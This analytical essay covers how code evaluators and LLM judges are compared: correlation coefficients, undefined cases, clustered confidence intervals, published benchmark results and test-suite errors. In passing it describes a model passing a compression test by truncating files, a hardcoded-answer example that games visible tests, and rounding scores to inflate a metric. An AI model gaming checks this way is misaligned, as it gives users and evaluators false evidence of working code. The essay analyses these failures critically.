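Coefficients in the same table may also use different groupings. In the CodeBERTScore experiments, Zhou and colleagues calculated Kendall's coefficient only among programs for the same question. They defined Pearson's over the whole dataset and stated no restriction for Spearman's. Their formula for Kendall's coefficient also leaves out ties, which makes it gamma. For Java, BLEU had a Kendall coefficient of 0.481 and a Spearman coefficient of 0.361. Tau-b and Spearman's coefficient can't produce that order on a single pool of programs, so the gap probably reflects how the coefficients were calculated rather than a property of BLEU.

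### Problems without a correlation

Tau-b and Spearman's coefficient are undefined for a problem when the evaluator gives every program the same score, or when all the programs pass or all fail. The average usually excludes such problems.

If each program for a problem passes with probability q, independently of the others, then the chance that k programs all get the same label is

qᵏ + (1 − q)ᵏ

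| Chance that a program passes | 5 programs | 20 programs | 200 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 13% |

If each problem has five programs, each with a 90% chance of passing, 59% of problems drop out because all their programs pass. About 80% of the remaining problems have exactly one failing program, so the coefficient depends on where the evaluator ranks that program. Even then, a perfect ordering of five untied scores gives a tau-b of only 0.63, because the limits set by the pass rate apply to each problem separately.

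The remaining problems are also unusual. Suppose a strong model has a 99% chance of passing on 80 problems and a 50% chance on another 20. With five programs per problem, about four of the 80 easier problems and 19 of the 20 harder ones have a defined coefficient. The harder problems make up a fifth of the benchmark but 83% of the problems in the average. With 20 programs per problem, they make up 58%. A stronger model therefore leaves fewer and less typical problems in the average, and the evaluator's correlation can change just because the researcher generated more programs.

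If a problem's labels are all the same, the correlation is undefined for every evaluator, but constant scores make it undefined only for the evaluator that gave them. Two evaluators' averages may therefore cover different problems. In the 2022 translation contest, MaTESe, whose scores often tie, had an average tau-b of 0.281 over 773 source texts, while Metric-X had 0.270 over 1,133. On the same 773 texts, Metric-X had a higher average than MaTESe, at 0.296.

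A developer could exploit this by banding scores, as Deutsch and colleagues did in an experiment that raised Metric-X's average tau-b. Translations of similar quality are hard to rank and tend to have similar scores, so banding often tied them and removed the hard texts from the average. The contest didn't adjust for the number of texts remaining, so an entrant could have raised its result just by rounding its scores.

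### Drop them, count them as zero, or pool the pairs

The same trick works on a small set of code problems. Suppose an evaluator gives distinct scores to ten programs for each of four problems:

| Problem | Pass / fail | Concordant pairs | Discordant pairs | tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 5 / 5 | 25 | 0 | 0.745 |
| Date parsing | 5 / 5 | 15 | 10 | 0.149 |
| Prime numbers | 9 / 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.447 |
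| Adding two numbers | 10 / 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The scores for the ten date-parsing programs are close together, so the developer now rounds all the scores just enough to tie those ten without creating ties within the other problems. The evaluator had a weak but real ability to rank the date-parsing programs and has now lost it, so a fair summary statistic should fall.

| Summary | Before rounding | After rounding |
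|---|---|---|
| Mean tau-b, undefined problems dropped | 0.447 | 0.596 |
| Mean tau-b, every undefined problem counted as 0 | 0.335 | 0.298 |
| Mean tau-b, only constant scores counted as 0 | 0.447 | 0.398 |
| Mean AUC over problems with both labels | 0.867 | 0.833 |
| Somers' D over all mixed pairs within problems | 0.661 | 0.576 |

Only dropping the undefined problems rewards the rounding.

Deutsch and colleagues considered counting undefined correlations as zero but objected that this penalises an evaluator for giving equal scores to translations that people also rated equal. With pass/fail labels, a researcher can avoid this by checking why the correlation is undefined. If a problem's programs all pass or all fail, the problem can't test whether the evaluator ranks passing programs above failing ones, so leaving it out is reasonable. If some pass and some fail but the evaluator scores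 them all the same, it has failed to distinguish them, and the correlation should be counted as zero.

The AUC makes this distinction without a special rule. It is 0.5 when the evaluator gives every program the same score, and is undefined only when a problem has no mixed pairs. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues average the AUC over all questions that have both right and wrong answers, weighting each question equally. Pairwise accuracy is never undefined, but it again gives credit for correct ties.

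Pooling the mixed pairs means adding up the concordant and discordant pairs from every problem before dividing. This is still a within-problem measure because it excludes pairs from different problems. A problem with a single failing program has less influence than one with ten, but evenly split problems dominate the result. With 20 programs, a 10/10 split gives 100 mixed pairs and a 19/1 split gives only 19. Averaging the per-problem AUCs is better if each problem should count equally, for example because users are equally likely to encounter any of them. Pooling is better if many problems have only one or two programs with the rarer label, since their individual AUCs are very noisy.

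Dilanni and Deutsch's correlation of score differences also pools the pairs from every source text. They set it to zero when it is undefined, which happens less often than with a separate coefficient for each text. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) classifies their method as "no-grouping", although the method never directly compares translations of different texts. Readers therefore can't tell from a grouping's name alone which pairs a study compared.

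A paper should give the formula or code for its coefficient, the number of programs per problem, and its rule for undefined values. It should also report how many problems contributed to each evaluator's average. If that number differs between evaluators, the paper should compare them again using only the problems that contributed to every evaluator's average.

### Intervals that resample problems

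A confidence interval shows how far a result might move with a different sample. Standard formulas assume independent observations, but programs for the same problem are not independent. An evaluator that misinterprets a problem may misjudge all 20 programs written for it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this dependence. The whole problem counts as one observation when its results are perfectly correlated, and the ordinary formula applies when they are uncorrelated.

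For problems with equal numbers of programs, a formula from survey statistics gives the size of the correction. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes it to Kish and calls it the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1)

Here k is the number of programs per problem, and ρ is the correlation between results for two programs for the same problem. The correct interval is wider than the ordinary one by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

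Suppose an evaluator gives the correct verdict on 80% of programs for 164 problems, and ρ is 0.2. These are the 95% intervals, in percentage points:

| Programs per problem | Total programs | Assuming independence | Design effect | Allowing for clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 820 | ±2.7 | 1.8 | ±3.7 |
| 20 | 3,280 | ±1.4 | 4.8 | ±3.0 |
| 200 | 32,800 | ±0.4 | 40.8 | ±2.8 |

With 20 programs per problem, the ordinary interval is less than half as wide as it should be, and with 200 it is less than a sixth as wide as it should be. The extra programs make the ordinary interval much narrower but barely narrow the correct one. The correct interval cannot get narrower than ±2.7, however many programs are added, because there are still only 164 problems.

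This calculation is for a percentage; for a correlation coefficient or an AUC, the usual method is the bootstrap. The researcher draws 164 problems at random from the original 164, allowing repeats, and keeps all the programs for each problem drawn. The researcher then computes the statistic on this new dataset, repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The Python library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups in this way. Resampling individual programs would again wrongly treat them as independent.

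Neither method is reliable with very few problems. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the normal approximation, including clustered ones, with fewer than a few hundred data points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and if 59% of them have no coefficient, 67 are left.

Confidence intervals for the correlation may need to resample the systems that wrote the programs as well as the problems. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, tested this for evaluators of text summaries, using data in which several systems had summarised the same documents. They split both the systems and the documents in half, computed a 95% interval on one half of the data, and checked whether it contained the correlation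 from the other half. Over 1,000 random splits, intervals that resampled only documents contained it 58–73% of the time, depending on the dataset and the kind of correlation. The range was 72–81% for resampling only systems and 82–98% for resampling both.

The 95% target is too strict. The correlation in the other half has its own sampling error, so an accurate 95% interval would contain it only about 83% of the time. Resampling only the documents gives intervals that are clearly too narrow even by the 83% standard.

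For code, the documents correspond to problems and the systems to the models that wrote the programs. Many checks of code evaluators use programs from a single model, so there are no other models to resample. An interval based on resampled problems then accounts for new problems given to the same model, but not for programs written by another model. Jiang and colleagues found that the judges' ranking changed between Claude's and Gemini's programs, which suggests that the uncertainty from switching models can be large.

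Comparing two evaluators requires another step, because their separate confidence intervals can overlap even when one is reliably better. Both have scored the same programs, so a problem that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Deutsch, Dror and Roth recommend a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two evaluators' scores at random and counts how often the resulting difference in correlation exceeds the observed one. To check the test's power, they weakened ROUGE by hiding some of each summary's words. The permutation test detected the damage more often than a paired bootstrap did, while Williams' test, a standard choice in translation research, almost never detected it.

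Their preferred version swaps the scores of each summary separately. With many programs per problem, it is safer to swap all the scores for a problem together, because those programs are related. For a within-problem average, this only requires computing the difference between the two evaluators' coefficients on each problem and flipping its sign at random. Both evaluators need a coefficient for every problem in the test, so when an evaluator gives every program the same score, its coefficient must be set to zero rather than left out.

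## What published comparisons of evaluators show

The papers that introduced CodeBERTScore (2023), ICE-Score (2023) and CodeJudge (2024) each compared a new evaluator with older ones, using HumanEval programs and their test results. In each paper, the new evaluator came first, at least on average. All three evaluators rely on language models that are now old, so the figures are mostly of historical interest, but they show how much the choice of coefficient and grouping can change a result. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 replace correlations with a task in which a judge picks which of two programs is correct.

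### Embeddings against word overlap

Zhou and colleagues built CodeBERTScore on CodeBERT, a neural network for code, and trained it further on GitHub programs in each language. Each layer of the network represents a token differently, so they tuned which layer to take the embeddings from. They used layer 7 for Java, 9 for Python, 10 for C++ and 11 for JavaScript. They also tuned the balance between precision (how well the generated program's tokens match the reference) and recall (how well the reference's tokens match the generated program). For comparisons with test results, they gave recall three times the weight of precision.

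They split the data into three parts and averaged the results. Each cell gives Kendall's coefficient and then Spearman's:

| Evaluator | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.481 / 0.361 | 0.112 / 0.301 | 0.393 / 0.352 | 0.248 / 0.343 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.496 / 0.324 | 0.175 / 0.201 | 0.366 / 0.326 | 0.261 / 0.299 |
| chrF | 0.532 / 0.319 | 0.319 / 0.321 | 0.394 / 0.379 | 0.302 / 0.374 |
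| METEOR | 0.558 / 0.383 | 0.301 / 0.321 | 0.418 / 0.402 | 0.324 / 0.415 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.553 / 0.369 | 0.327 / 0.393 | 0.422 / 0.415 | 0.319 / 0.402 |

CodeBERTScore has the highest average on both coefficients, but its lead over METEOR, which matches single words and also favours recall, is tiny. Their Kendall averages are 0.405 and 0.400, and METEOR is ahead in Java and JavaScript. CodeBERTScore's Kendall coefficients had standard deviations of 0.054 to 0.090 across the three parts of the data. The difference between the two evaluators may vary less than that, since both scored the same programs, but these results don't show a clear winner.

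The tuning is also awkward for an evaluator meant for code without tests, because choosing a layer requires test results. Someone working in a fifth language would have to guess which layer to use, but could narrow the guess because the correlation generally rose with deeper layers and fell again near the last one.

Later comparisons did not show that CodeBERTScore was better than METEOR. Zhuo found METEOR slightly ahead on HumanEval, both within problems and when all problems were pooled. Tong and Zhang found CodeBERTScore slightly ahead on HumanEval but well behind (0.133 against METEOR's 0.247) on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that use many software libraries. Both evaluators rarely give tied scores, so these comparisons are fair.

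Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, tested similarity more directly. They rewrote short Python programs in ways that kept the behaviour, such as renaming a variable or turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop, and in ways that changed it, such as replacing a plus with a minus. An evaluator should score the equivalent rewrites higher. They measured this with average precision, where random scores would get about 42% on their test set. CodeBERTScore reached 47.5%, METEOR 52.1% and chrF 55.3%. Low values are unsurprising because the rewrites are deliberately hard for anything that relies on surface similarity, but CodeBERTScore uses embeddings, which were supposed to help with such cases.

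Zhou and colleagues also tried distinguishability, an alternative to correlation that was proposed with CrystalBLEU, a variant of BLEU. It is the average similarity of programs that do the same thing divided by the average similarity of programs that don't. In Java, CodeBERTScore got 9.56 and CrystalBLEU got 5.96. When Zhou and colleagues raised CodeBERTScore's scores to a high power, the ratio rose to 120,000, although the order of the scores didn't change. They took this as another reason to compare evaluators by ranking.

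### Language models as judges

ICE-Score's prompt tells GPT-3.5 to check the program line by line against what the problem requires. A score of 0 means that it would fail all possible tests, and a 4 that it would pass them all. Codex had left nearly 200 programs per problem, too many to rate at a reasonable cost, so Zhuo drew 20 at random for each. These are the averages over four languages:

| Evaluator | Within problems: Kendall | Within problems: Spearman | Pooled: Kendall | Pooled: Spearman |
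|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.225 | 0.268 | 0.248 | 0.304 |
| METEOR | 0.251 | 0.298 | 0.309 | 0.379 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.243 | 0.291 | 0.275 | 0.336 |
| ICE-Score, no reference | 0.336 | 0.343 | 0.313 | 0.322 |
| ICE-Score with reference | 0.330 | 0.340 | 0.409 | 0.431 |

Giving GPT-3.5 a reference solution makes no real difference to the correlation within problems but raises the pooled coefficient by almost 0.1. The reference may help GPT-3.5 score consistently across problems, which matters only when programs for different problems are compared.

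Without a reference solution, ICE-Score is level with METEOR on the pooled Kendall coefficient but clearly behind on Spearman's. The coefficients disagree because of ties. An evaluator with five possible scores must tie at least a fifth of all pairs, which inflates its tau-b. We can correct for this without knowing the pass rate, because both evaluators scored the same programs. With a fifth of pairs tied, ICE-Score's Somers' D can be at most 0.89 times that of an untied evaluator with the same tau-b. In Java, ICE-Score's tau-b of 0.330 is therefore equivalent to at most 0.295 for an untied evaluator, below METEOR's 0.318. METEOR is also ahead in JavaScript after the correction, and in Python even before it. So in at least three of the four languages, METEOR, a word-matching metric, ordered the pooled programs better with a reference solution than GPT-3.5 did without one.

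GPT-3.5 had probably seen HumanEval's Python problems during training, as Zhuo acknowledges. There is no sign that this helped ICE-Score, since Python was its weakest language when it had no reference solution.

Tong and Zhang tested CodeJudge on HumanEval-X (a multilingual version of HumanEval) in five programming languages, on 100 competition problems from APPS, and on BigCodeBench. They also asked GPT-3.5 directly whether each program was correct, without first having it write the analysis that CodeJudge requires. The table gives tau-b and, where they reported it, the percentage of correct verdicts. For ICE-Score, they counted only a rating of 4 as a verdict that the program was correct.

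| Evaluator | HumanEval-X | APPS | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.357 | 0.085 | 0.247 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.372 | 0.008 | 0.133 |
| ICE-Score with reference | 0.475 (70.9%) | 0.224 (60.0%) | 0.321 (66.9%) |
| Direct question with reference | 0.570 (76.0%) | 0.103 (52.7%) | 0.251 (65.8%) |
| Direct question, no reference | 0.390 (65.2%) | −0.058 (40.3%) | 0.131 (41.7%) |
| CodeJudge with reference | 0.612 (80.6%) | 0.354 (68.3%) | 0.392 (74.6%) |
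| CodeJudge, no reference | 0.502 (73.1%) | 0.153 (57.0%) | 0.317 (54.6%) |

The soundest comparison is between CodeJudge and the direct question, because both use the same model to give yes/no answers about the same programs. The written analysis helped on every benchmark. Using a stronger model, Llama-3-70B, as the judge also helped, raising CodeJudge's coefficient on HumanEval-X to 0.681.

More reasoning sometimes made evaluations worse. A general instruction to think step by step lowered CodeJudge's accuracy on HumanEval-X by about three percentage points. In one of Tong and Zhang's examples, GPT-3.5 identified the submitted program as an empty function, wrote a complete solution, and then judged its own solution correct.

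Tong and Zhang also inspected 600 wrong verdicts, many of them from APPS. They attributed 52.83% to misreading the program's logic and 26.42% to misreading the task. In the other 20.75%, the judge penalized code for lacking error handling that the task didn't require, such as a check for invalid input. These percentages can't describe 600 cases, since 26.42% of 600 is 158.5. They match 28, 14 and 11 cases out of 53, so the classification may cover a smaller set. The third kind of mistake is an error only by the standard of the tests, since a reviewer at a software company might well ask for the same error handling.

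### Four results for one evaluator

All three papers report Kendall coefficients for CodeBERTScore on HumanEval problems, and none of them agree:

| Coefficient and programs | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma within problems, Codex programs | 0.553 | 0.327 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Tau-b within problems, 20 Codex programs each | 0.356 | 0.166 | 0.262 | 0.189 |
| Tau-b pooled, the same sample | 0.281 | 0.243 | 0.313 | 0.261 |
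| Tau-b pooled, a different sample | 0.303 | 0.375 | 0.495 | 0.363 |

The top row comes from Zhou and colleagues, the middle two from Zhuo, and the bottom one from Tong and Zhang. Java has the highest coefficient in the top row and the lowest in the bottom one. In Zhuo's pooled comparison, CodeBERTScore has 0.281 and is behind ICE-Score. Comparing CodeBERTScore's 0.553 for Java from its own paper with ICE-Score's 0.330 from another would make CodeBERTScore look far better in Java.

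Most of the drop from 0.553 to 0.356 could come from the change of formula alone, with no change in the evaluator. When an evaluator gives every program a different score, gamma equals Somers' D, while tau-b equals Somers' D times a factor that depends on the pass rate. If five or six of the 20 programs for every problem had the rarer label, a Somers' D of 0.553 would correspond to a tau-b of about 0.35 to 0.37. The real split varies by problem, and the samples differ too, so this calculation shows only that the two results are compatible.

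The use of gamma also helps explain why CodeBERTScore's Kendall coefficient in Java (0.553) is higher than its Spearman coefficient (0.369). The pass rate limits Spearman's coefficient but not gamma.

The other papers used SciPy's default, tau-b, and their tables fit the ratios that tau-b should give. For a large pool of programs with untied scores, Spearman's coefficient should be 1.22 times Kendall's. Two sets of published figures match this ratio: Zhuo's pooled results for BLEU in Java (Spearman 0.326, Kendall 0.267) and Tong and Zhang's results for CodeBLEU on HumanEval-X (Spearman 0.442, Kendall 0.362). When the coefficients are calculated within problems that have 20 programs each, the ratio should be 1.195, and Zhuo's BLEU figures for Java give 1.19. For yes/no verdicts the two coefficients should be equal, and CodeJudge's are both 0.612.

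This makes the ratio a useful check when a paper doesn't describe its grouping. Tong and Zhang's accuracies are consistent with 396 programs per language, which would be three for each of 132 problems. If they had averaged over groups of three, the ratio would be 1.06. Their ratio is 1.22, so they must have pooled the programs.

### How far ahead CodeJudge really was

CodeJudge's correlation on HumanEval-X is much higher than METEOR's (0.612 against 0.357), but the two evaluators use different scales. If half of the programs passed, METEOR's Somers' D would be 0.357 / 0.707, or about 0.50. CodeJudge's would be 0.61, because at that pass rate its Somers' D is twice its accuracy minus 1. The gap would shrink from 0.255 to about 0.11, so the difference in scales would account for more than half of it.

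None of the three papers gives the pass rates of its samples, but Tong and Zhang's results rule out some values. If half the programs pass, a yes/no judge's coefficient must be at least twice its accuracy minus 1. CodeJudge was right 79.29% of the time in Go, so its coefficient would have been at least 0.586 if half the programs had passed, but it was 0.543. Similar calculations for other pass rates show that the rate in Go must have been below about 37% or above about 63%.

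By the same calculation, the pass rate on BigCodeBench is either below about 34% or above about 66%. A judge that always gave the more common answer would therefore be right at least about 66% of the time. CodeJudge without a reference was right only 54.6% of the time, even though its coefficient of 0.317 shows that its verdicts were related to the test results. It must have given one of the two answers much too often.

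Readers can also compare a yes/no judge with an untied evaluator without knowing the pass rate. Tau-b equals Somers' D times √(n₁n₀/U), where U is the number of pairs with different scores. When both evaluators score the same programs, n₁n₀ is the same for both and cancels. U includes every pair for an untied evaluator but at most about half of them for a yes/no judge. The judge's tau-b must therefore be at least about √2 (1.41) times the other evaluator's for its Somers' D to be as high.

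Applied to Tong and Zhang's results for each language, with GPT-3.5 as CodeJudge's model, the rule gives this:

| Language | CodeBERTScore | CodeBERTScore × 1.41 | CodeJudge with reference | CodeJudge, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 0.303 | 0.429 | 0.638 | 0.508 |
| C++ | 0.375 | 0.530 | 0.580 | 0.474 |
| Python | 0.495 | 0.700 | 0.707 | 0.629 |
| JavaScript | 0.363 | 0.513 | 0.591 | 0.453 |
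| Go | 0.324 | 0.458 | 0.543 | 0.446 |

With a reference, CodeJudge exceeds the threshold in every language, though barely in Python. This shows only that CodeJudge could have the higher Somers' D, because the threshold assumes that half of CodeJudge's answers are yes. Without a reference, CodeJudge falls below the threshold in C++, Python, JavaScript and Go, so CodeBERTScore ordered the programs better in those four languages, whatever the pass rate.

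This changes one of Tong and Zhang's main conclusions, that CodeJudge without a reference still beats the older evaluators that have one in most settings. On HumanEval-X, CodeJudge's tau-b without a reference is higher than CodeBERTScore's in all five languages, but once we allow for ties, that lead can remain only in Java.

Somers' D measures ordering, so it may undervalue CodeJudge, which was built to give verdicts. To get verdicts from CodeBERTScore, a user needs both a reference solution and a cutoff, and Tong and Zhang didn't test how accurate those verdicts would be. A judge that also reported its confidence would have fewer ties and might rank programs much better than one that only answers yes or no.

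### Choosing between two programs

Research on judges has since moved on from HumanEval. In a survey by He and colleagues, 27 of the 42 studies had language models judge generated code. CodeJudgeBench, Jiang and colleagues' benchmark of matched pairs, appeared as a preprint in 2025 and at the ACL conference in July 2026. The preprint has 5,352 pairs based on competition problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. In 2,103 pairs the judge chooses between two solutions, in 2,409 between two attempts to repair a faulty program, and in 840 between two proposed tests.

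Jiang and colleagues tested 26 judges. They showed the judges each pair of answers twice, with the correct answer once in each position, and averaged the results. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Judge | Solutions | Repairs | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
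| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 57.8% | 51.5% | 56.6% |
| Self-Taught-70B | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% |

The top four are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The bottom two were trained specifically as judges and did little better than guessing. Qwen3-8B beat Self-Taught-70B on all three tasks despite being about a ninth of its size. The newest judges in the table are from 2025, and much stronger models have come out since, so the percentages only describe models available by that year.

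Accuracy on pairs avoids most of the problems with the older tables. The pass rate doesn't limit its maximum, and the judge gives no scores whose spacing could affect the result. If a judge did give scores, its accuracy on one random pair per problem would estimate the average AUC within problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82% would be an AUC of 0.82, or a Somers' D of 0.64.

A judge that compares programs directly can contradict itself, preferring one program to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Good results on single pairs therefore don't guarantee that it can pick the best of several. Jiang and colleagues tested this with five programs per problem, counting a correct program as recognised only if the judge preferred it to every failing one. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 81.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct programs but only 42.5% of its own. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B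 were nearly equal on single pairs (72.9% and 72.4%), but scored 29.9% and 37.2% on sets of five programs written by Gemini. Jiang and colleagues think AceReason probably did worse because it is sensitive to the order of the programs.

Jiang and colleagues call a pair in the benchmark hard if few of the strongest judges got it right, so low scores on hard pairs are partly a result of the definition. Qwen3-14B's 43.5% on hard pairs of solutions therefore doesn't mean that it would do worse than chance on difficult programming problems in general.

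Ties can still distort accuracy on pairs if the method allows them. Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, tested MARCH, a system in which one copy of a model writes an assessment of a solution, a second splits it into separate claims, and a third checks the claims. The solution with more claims that pass the check wins. Qwen3 models judged 73.4% of CodeJudgeBench pairs correctly when prompted directly and 20.7% through MARCH.

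MARCH did so badly mainly because it tied most pairs, and each tie counted as a failure. In the worst case Aly and colleagues describe, it was right 4.4% of the time, while the same model, asked directly, was right 43.7% of the time. MARCH tied 78% to 95% of comparisons, so counting each tie as half right would raise the 4.4% to between 43% and 52%, about the same as the direct judge on those pairs and as random guessing. On 76.6% of comparisons, MARCH used the same questions for both solutions. When Aly and colleagues withheld its answer in those cases, it answered about half of the comparisons and got 36.9% of them right, still far below the direct judge.

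### Order, wording and repeated runs

A judge's verdict often depends on which program comes first. Jiang and colleagues found that moving the correct program from one position to the other changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to choose the second program. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected of the judges they tested.

*Bias in the Loop* went further and added short notes to the prompt while leaving both programs unchanged. One note described the first assistant as confident and the second as hesitant. Another described the first response as long and detailed and the second as concise. Neither note said anything about whether the code worked. These are the results for two small open models choosing between solutions:

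| Judge and note | Correct program first | Correct program second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, no note | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, first is confident | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, first is detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, no note | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, first is confident | 76.4% | 66.9% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, first is detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% | 68.9% |

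When a note described the first assistant as confident, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first program about 92% of the time, whether or not it was correct, but its average accuracy barely changed. Averaging over both orders, the usual precaution, stops a preference for one position from raising or lowering the result, but it also hides the preference. Reporting accuracy for each order separately would reveal it, and so would giving credit only when the judge is right in both orders, as in the all-or-nothing scoring of *DELULU*'s pairs. Under that scoring, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B could get at most 8.4% with the "confident" note.

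The audit also tested a GPT model, but only with the correct program first. Its accuracy on solutions was 80.0% without a note, 89.2% with a note describing the first program as a refined revision, and 70.0% with the note about detail. The rise to 89.2% could come from a stronger preference for the first program rather than better judgment.

An evaluator can give different verdicts even when the prompt is identical. Qwen3-4B judged the same pairs twice with some randomness in its output, and it gave the same verdict 83.6% of the time for solutions, 91.4% for repairs and 70.6% for tests. When two verdicts on a pair differ, one of them must be wrong, so inconsistency alone makes about 8% of the verdicts on solutions and 15% of those on tests wrong.

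Some judges fail to give a usable verdict. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B answered in the required format about 99% of the time, but a general-purpose Qwen model did so only about 44% of the time and often kept writing until it reached its length limit. If a study leaves out the missing verdicts, the reported accuracy covers only the pairs that the judge answered, so two judges' percentages may be based on different sets of programs.

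## How test suites mislabel programs

A test suite can pass a program that doesn't solve the problem (a false pass) or fail one that does (a false fail). The comparisons so far don't account for these errors because they treat every test label as correct. Researchers who audited benchmarks have found both kinds of error, in short exercises and in large software projects. They disagree about how common the errors are, partly because it is often hard to say whether a program is wrong.

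### Wrong programs that pass

The simplest cause is a missing input. One HumanEval problem asks for a sorted list of the elements that two lists share. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show an answer from ChatGPT that comes down to this:

```python
shared = sorted(set(a) & set(b))
return list(set(shared))
```

One program that passes HumanEval's tests sorts a list, but its last line turns the list back into a set, and a Python set doesn't keep its elements in order. If both input lists are 6, 8, 1, the program returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8. It passes because the lists in HumanEval's tests are so short that the numbers come out sorted anyway. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) reports 19 more programs that passed HumanEval's tests but were found to be wrong on manual inspection, including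 one that mishandles an input of 0.

A suite can also have the right input but check too little of the output. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, describe a task about saving compressed snapshots. In outline, the official check was this:

```python
assert len(new_file) < len(old_file)
```

One model passed a test by cutting bytes off a valid compressed file, which corrupted the file. A test that decompressed the file and checked its contents would have caught this.

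If a model can see the tests, it can write a program that works only for them:

```python
def add_one(numbers):
    if numbers == [1, 2, 3]:
        return [2, 3, 4]
    return numbers
```

The usual defence is to hide some tests. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 185 Python tasks, splits its 1,697 test functions into 799 that models may see and 898 hidden ones that decide the grade.

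### Correct programs that fail

A test with a wrong expected answer fails every program that gives the right one. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) prints this test from MBPP as an example:

```python
assert empty_dit([{1, 2}, {}, {}]) == True
```

The function should check whether all the dictionaries in a list are empty, but the test input includes {1, 2}, which is a set in Python. A programmer who ignores everything except dictionaries would return True, while one who treats the set as a badly written dictionary would return False. The StarCoder 2 team mark True as wrong, but in the same example they argue that a list containing two empty dictionaries and a non-empty array should give True, because the array isn't a dictionary. By that rule, True is also right for the input with {1, 2}. Because the input is ambiguous, either expected answer fails programs that follow the other reading.

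A faulty reference solution can produce wrong expected answers in bulk. HumanEval's reference for checking dates contains this line:

```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates "and" before "or", so the line makes the reference solution reject day 31 in every month, including valid dates such as 31 December 1999. None of HumanEval's original tests exposes the bug, so it did not affect their results. But a researcher who generates new inputs and saves the reference solution's outputs as the right answers, as Dong and colleagues did for CodeScore, must first fix such bugs, or the new tests will fail correct programs.

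Tests can also depend on requirements that the description never states. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from a project called Pylint, whose test file begins by importing a function:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation
```

A task description may ask for a new feature without giving the name that the tests use for it. A program that adds the feature under any other name then fails before the first test runs.

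In other cases the description allows several answers and the test accepts only one. Suppose the task is to find the positions of two numbers that add up to 4:

```python
assert find_pair([1, 3, 2, 2], 4) == [0, 1]
```

The positions 2 and 3 are equally correct, but this test rejects them. Exact comparison of decimal numbers causes the same kind of error.

Time limits are harder to classify. This function gives the right Fibonacci number for every n from 0 upwards:

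```python
def fib(n):
    return n if n < 2 else fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

For n = 40, though, the function calls itself more than 300 million times and would fail under a limit of a few seconds. This is a false fail if the task doesn't require speed, but task descriptions often don't specify this. Liu and colleagues counted three HumanEval reference solutions as defective because they were slow. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) left time limits out of its bug counts because nobody can recover what the problem setters intended.

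Finally, some tests are unstable, which means that the same program can pass on one run and fail on the next:

```python
assert greeting() == "Good morning"
```

A test that depends on the time of day can pass a correct program before noon and fail it in the afternoon. The usual way to check for inconsistent results is to repeat the test. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, used 20 runs, which catches tests that depend on chance but could miss one that depends on the time of day.

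### How much a pass can establish

No set of tests can prove that a program is correct unless the problem has only a few possible inputs. For any suite, someone could write a program that stores the expected answers and returns 0 for every other input.

More tests do make a false pass less likely. If a program is wrong on a share f of all inputs, and a tester picks n inputs independently at random, the chance that it passes every test is

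(1 − f)ⁿ

If test inputs are chosen at random, a bug that affects 1% of inputs has a 92% chance of going undetected in eight tests, about HumanEval's average, but only a 0.05% chance in 764. A bug that affects one input in 10,000 still has a 93% chance of going undetected in 764 tests. Real testers catch more of the bugs they can anticipate, because they deliberately choose unusual inputs.

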